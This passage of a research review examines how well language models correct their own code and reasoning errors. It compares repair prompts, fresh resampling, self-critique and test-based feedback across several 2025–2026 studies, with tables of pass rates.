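The models are old, but part of the difficulty comes from the task itself. A model can't simply retract a wrong operator as it could a sentence of reasoning, so it has to compensate for it later or rewrite the function. When a separate model first rewrote the most suspicious line, CodeGen-2B's pass rate rose to 24.9 percent. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) also uses code, but it plants the mistake in a human's repair instruction, so it tests how models handle bad advice rather than their own reasoning.

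A reasoning model that checks its work in mathematics probably also checks its code. Over 98 percent of Tsui's fine-tuning examples were not about mathematics, yet training on them improved error correction on mathematics problems.

The high recovery rates for planted errors probably don't carry over to flawed reasoning that precedes code. Most of the planted errors were slips in problems the model could solve, while the most important flaws in reasoning before code are misread requirements, missing cases and wrong algorithms. In *Are They All Good?*, only 3 percent of the programs that followed flawed reasoning passed their tests, which is close to Phan and colleagues' result for natural errors and far below their result for planted ones. The 3 percent figure may be somewhat low, because the annotators knew which programs had failed.

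Planted errors could still help answer the main question, because the experimenter knows exactly where each error appears. An experimenter could take reasoning that led to a correct program, replace one step of the plan with a wrong one, and run a verifier after every further sentence and line of code. The delay would be the number of tokens between the planted step and the point at which the verifier flags an error. Flags on continuations in which the model repaired the plan by itself would count as false alarms. To keep the errors realistic, the wrong steps should come from the same model's failed attempts at the same task.

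## Trials of repair after code has failed

In practice, a model has to deal with its own errors rather than ones a researcher planted. After a program fails, the model can try again in several ways. In repair, it reads the failed program and the test output, then writes a corrected version. In self-critique, it judges its own work without outside information. In resampling, it gets the original task again without seeing the earlier attempt.

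### Why fresh attempts are the control

Any kind of retry raises the success rate, because a model's output varies between attempts. If each fresh attempt at a task has a 20 percent chance of passing, at least one of four will pass 59 percent of the time. A trial that compares repair with a single attempt therefore overstates the benefit of feedback, because it includes gains that repetition alone would have produced. A fair trial compares repair with the same number of fresh attempts.

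Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, made this comparison with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python tasks. After a failure, each model had up to eight retries. It was given the task alone, its failed program with a notice that the program was wrong, the failed program with the real test output, or the failed program and test output with an instruction to diagnose the fault in prose first. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

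| Parameters | No retry | Task alone | Program and notice | Program and test output | Same, with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, fresh attempts gained 18.3 percentage points over no retry, while repair from test output gained 12.2. Fresh attempts also used the fewest tokens at every model size. Giving models the real test output had no detectable advantage over telling them only that the code had failed.

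Verma attributes this to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33 to 68 percent of retries, compared with 2 to 14 percent of fresh attempts. Sun and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why models often repaired partial code better than complete programs. Longer prompts don't seem to be the cause, since adding solved examples of other tasks made no detectable difference. The harm was greatest in models with the worst first attempts, which makes sense if they were anchoring on worse programs.

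If fresh attempts work as well as repair, detecting an error early is useful mainly because it saves tokens for the next attempt, and the verifier doesn't need to locate the error. Fresh attempts still depend on outside feedback, though. In Verma's experiment, test results determined when each model could stop, whatever the prompt contained.

### Whether the content of the feedback matters

Two placebo-controlled trials examined more closely what small models gain from feedback. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 model-task pairs in which all eight earlier attempts had failed. Each type of prompt then got four more attempts. Fresh attempts solved 26 of the 290 pairs, and prompts with the failed program and facts from running it also solved 26. The reported differences imply that prompts with the failed program and generic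 bullet points solved 11, and those with the failed program alone solved 8.

In this trial, real information about the failure helped only enough to offset the harm of showing the failed program. The advantage over generic bullet points reversed in a small separate sample, so it may not be reliable.

İşcan's *Form, Not Content?* (July 2026) tested a more elaborate system that learns from a model's errors and writes the repair prompts. İşcan registered the comparisons and decision rules in advance. On 40 hard tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 10 with prompts containing real error information, 12 with a placebo that had the same layout but no information about the error, and 8 with error information from a different task. Training the model on error information did not help either. It solved 8 tasks after training on 1,964 real pairings of tasks and errors, 10 after training on shuffled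 pairings, and 8 without training.

The trial was too small to show that content doesn't matter. Each comparison depended on the six to eight tasks that only one of the two conditions solved. To reach the usual threshold for significance, the better condition would have had to win all six, or at least seven of eight. The counts also come only from public tests, because İşcan had planned to run the hidden tests only if the first results were positive.

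In models this small, the content of feedback seems to add little beyond what fresh attempts provide. This may be because small models are bad at using feedback, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

### Gains per attempt in larger models

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four chances to repair a failed program, each time showing the model its latest attempt and the error message. The table shows the cumulative share of HumanEval tasks solved and the total gain on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems.

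| Model | First attempt | After one repair | After four repairs | Gain on MBPP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 73.2% | 76.8% | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 89.6% | 93.3% | 23.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 84.8% | 89.6% | 17.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% | 91.5% | 93.9% | 20.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 90.2% | 92.7% | 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 30.0 |
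| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 82.9% | 90.2% | 25.7 |

The first repair helped most in every model. The tasks that are easiest to fix drop out first, so later repairs can help less even if the model is just as good at repair as before. Suppose half of the failed tasks have a 50 percent chance of success on each retry and the other half have none. The first retry then fixes 25 percent of the original failures, the second 12.5 percent and the third about 6 percent.

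Stronger models generally repaired a larger share of their failures. On HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B eventually fixed 30 percent, Llama 3.3 70B 61 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 73 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of 17 points is harder to interpret because some of its first failures may not have been programming errors. According to Arimbur, its reasoning sometimes interfered with the software that extracts code from a response.

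Repair rates also varied by type of error. On HumanEval, models repaired about 77 percent of undefined names and 66 percent of syntax errors, but only 45 percent of programs that ran and gave a wrong result. An error message about an undefined name practically contains the fix, while a failed test gives little hint of the cause. Errors that tools can catch while the model is still writing therefore tend to be easier to repair.

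Arimbur also compared repair with resampling for four of the models, allowing five attempts in total. Resampling solved more tasks with Llama 3.1 8B (79.9 versus 76.8 percent), the two methods tied with Qwen3 32B, and repair solved more with Llama 3.3 70B (93.3 versus 90.9 percent) and Scout (89.6 versus 86.0 percent). This fits Verma's finding that showing a model its failed program does less harm as first attempts improve. But the difference for Llama 3.3 70B is four tasks, and the repair attempts used a different randomness setting from the resampled ones.

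Repair also used fewer tokens, but that comparison looks unfair to resampling, because repair stopped at the first success while resampling seems to have drawn five programs for every task. With the same stopping rule, resampling would have needed only one program for most tasks.

Reasoning before a repair seemed to help. Two repairs added 12.2 points to Llama 3.3 70B's score when the prompt asked it to work through the error step by step, and 6.7 points when the prompt was minimal. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 11.6 and 9.8 points. Some of the 70B model's larger difference may be noise, since its first-attempt score varied by 3 points between runs with the same first-attempt prompt.

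### Revising the reasoning instead of the program

In the trials so far, the model received its failed code. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, also had a model revise its reasoning. They first collected reasoning from six reasoning models on 100 BigCodeBench tasks and had 21 people with computer science training rate it.

The raters found incomplete reasoning in 44.5 percent of the 600 responses, inefficient reasoning in 33.5 percent and faulty logic in 7.5 percent. Failure to handle edge cases, such as missing values, was the most common single flaw. Faulty logic included contradictions, unjustified steps and misread requirements. In one example, the task was to copy certain files into an archive, but the model's plan also deleted the originals. In another, the model's plan included a special case for one random seed, only to reproduce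 the example in the task description.

These ratings were only weakly related to whether the program worked. The correlation between completeness and failure was −0.22 on hard tasks and −0.10 on the others. In *Are They All Good?*, by contrast, nearly every program that followed flawed reasoning failed. However, the annotators in that study had seen the test results, while Xue and colleagues gave their raters only the task and the reasoning.

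For the revision trial, Xue and colleagues chose 26 tasks that OpenAI's o3-mini had failed and for which raters had found problems in its reasoning. The model received its old reasoning, with a hint about the type of flaw in one version and without a hint in the other. It solved one task in each version, so it recovered 2 of the 26, about the same share as the 20 of 266 failed tasks that Di Cicco recovered.

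The revised reasoning received nearly perfect ratings. With hints, it scored 0.98 for efficiency, 1.00 for logic and 0.99 for completeness. Without hints, it scored 0.97 to 0.98 on all three. Xue and colleagues call this an improvement, but they don't give ratings for the same 26 tasks before revision. Over all 100 tasks, o3-mini's original reasoning had already averaged 0.97 to 0.98, so there was little room to improve.

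So reasoning can look almost flawless to a reader and still lead to a program that fails. The raters may not have read the reasoning that produced the code. OpenAI hides o3-mini's internal reasoning, so they probably saw only the steps that the model wrote out on request.

The trial also had no resampling control. The two versions made 52 attempts in total, so fresh attempts that succeeded 4 percent of the time on average would have done equally well. The trial is therefore weak evidence both that revising the reasoning helped and that o3-mini is worse at correcting reasoning than at correcting code.

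### Code as a subject and tests as feedback

Models might correct code better than other work because code is easier for them to check, or because tests give reliable feedback. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) applied self-correction methods to programming, mathematics and what they class as commonsense reasoning, with about 100 questions from each dataset. None of the methods showed the model any test output, so the study helps to separate the two explanations.

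Only four of their methods have results for programming. Two rely only on the model's own knowledge, and two also consult search engines or other sources. To keep the comparison fair, the table averages these four on every dataset.

| Dataset | Subject | Accuracy before correction | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Programming | 72.7% | +1.1 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 86.5% | +2.6 |
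| MATH | Mathematics | 75.1% | +4.3 |
| AQUA | Mathematics | 61.2% | +7.0 |
| HotpotQA | Commonsense | 80.8% | +1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense | 80.0% | −0.9 |
| GPQA | Commonsense | 18.6% | +11.5 |

Without test output, models corrected code no better than they corrected mathematics, and perhaps worse. The large gain on GPQA is suspicious because each question has four options and the initial accuracy was below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Some of the gain may have come from fixing the way models gave their answers. Most of the models are also old.

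*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) tested reliable outside feedback on problems other than programming. An early version of GPT-4 attempted arithmetic puzzles, graph colouring and planning problems, all of which have solutions that a simple program can check. For example, a colouring is valid if no two connected points have the same colour.

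GPT-4 performed worse in most of these domains when it checked its own solutions, because it often rejected valid ones. Samanta and colleagues found a similar problem when models had to judge their own answers.

A correct outside checker raised performance substantially in every domain. The amount of detail it gave about the error often made little difference. Most of the gain remained when Stechly and colleagues only resampled, repeating the original prompt until the checker accepted a solution.

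The two studies suggest that the advantage comes from outside feedback. Models gained little on code without test results, but a lot on puzzles when something else could check the answer. Code differs from other tasks mainly because so much of it comes with a compiler and tests.

### Frontier models and the tests they write

The stronger models of 2025 and 2026 depend less on running code than these results might suggest. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 coding agents on 200 SWE-bench tasks, with and without permission to run tests and project code. Permission raised the share of issues resolved by an average of only 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Under a stricter ban, tested on 100 of the tasks, Claude's success rate fell from 67 to 63 percent. Samples this small could easily miss a real difference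 of a few points.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports a similar result for Claude Opus 5 on 45 tasks. When the model had no shell to run code in, its results differed from those of three ordinary runs in 4 of 135 comparisons. The ordinary runs differed from one another in 6 of 135.

These models evidently succeed mostly without outside feedback, either because their first attempt is right or because they find their mistakes by reading and reasoning. Their own checks miss most of the remaining failures. When the agents that Lin and colleagues studied failed the official tests, their patches had passed the agents' own checks 81 to 100 percent of the time. The agents' tests may have contained the same mistakes as their patches, as the verifiers' tests did in *Verification Trap*.

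In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much repair would improve with better tests. One agent writes a test from the issue description, without seeing any attempted fix. The system confirms that the test fails on the original code, then freezes the test. A second agent can then revise its fix up to five times using the test results. The table gives the share of issues resolved on SWE-bench Verified (a human-checked selection of tasks) and on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

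| Source of the tests | GPT-5.6, Verified | GPT-5.6, Pro | Qwen3.5-35B, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 81.5% | 61.6% | 61.2% |
| Written by Qwen3.5-35B | Not reported | Not reported | 57.3% |
| Written by GPT-5.6 | 85.7% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| From the benchmark | 89.7% | 73.4% | 69.4% |

The Qwen results show that the content of feedback can greatly affect repair in models of this size. Qwen's own tests made its repairs worse, while GPT-5.6's tests made them better under the same revision limit. Only 22 percent of Qwen's tests both failed on the original code and passed on the reference fix, compared with 88 percent of GPT-5.6's. A bad test can lead the model to change a correct fix to meet a wrong requirement.

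The gains over using no tests are harder to interpret because Tao and colleagues did not compare them with the gains from the same number of fresh attempts. The benchmark's tests also help determine whether a fix counts as correct, so feedback from them is more useful than what a programmer would normally have.

Even so, GPT-5.6 could correct many errors that its own tests had not exposed. On SWE-bench Pro, its own tests added 0.7 points, while the benchmark's tests added 11.8. But with the benchmark's tests, the model recovered a net total of only 31 percent of its original failures on Pro and 44 percent on Verified, so a reliable sign of an error was often not enough for the model to correct it.

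The evidence therefore does not strongly support the claim that an inherent difference between code and reasoning lets models catch errors in code but not correct their reasoning. Models correct their work more reliably when an accurate outside check exposes the error, and code offers such checks more often than prose does. Many failures in recent frontier models persist because the model misunderstands the task and never detects the mistake. A direct test would give one model equally reliable feedback on its written plan and on its code, then compare the revisions of each with fresh attempts.
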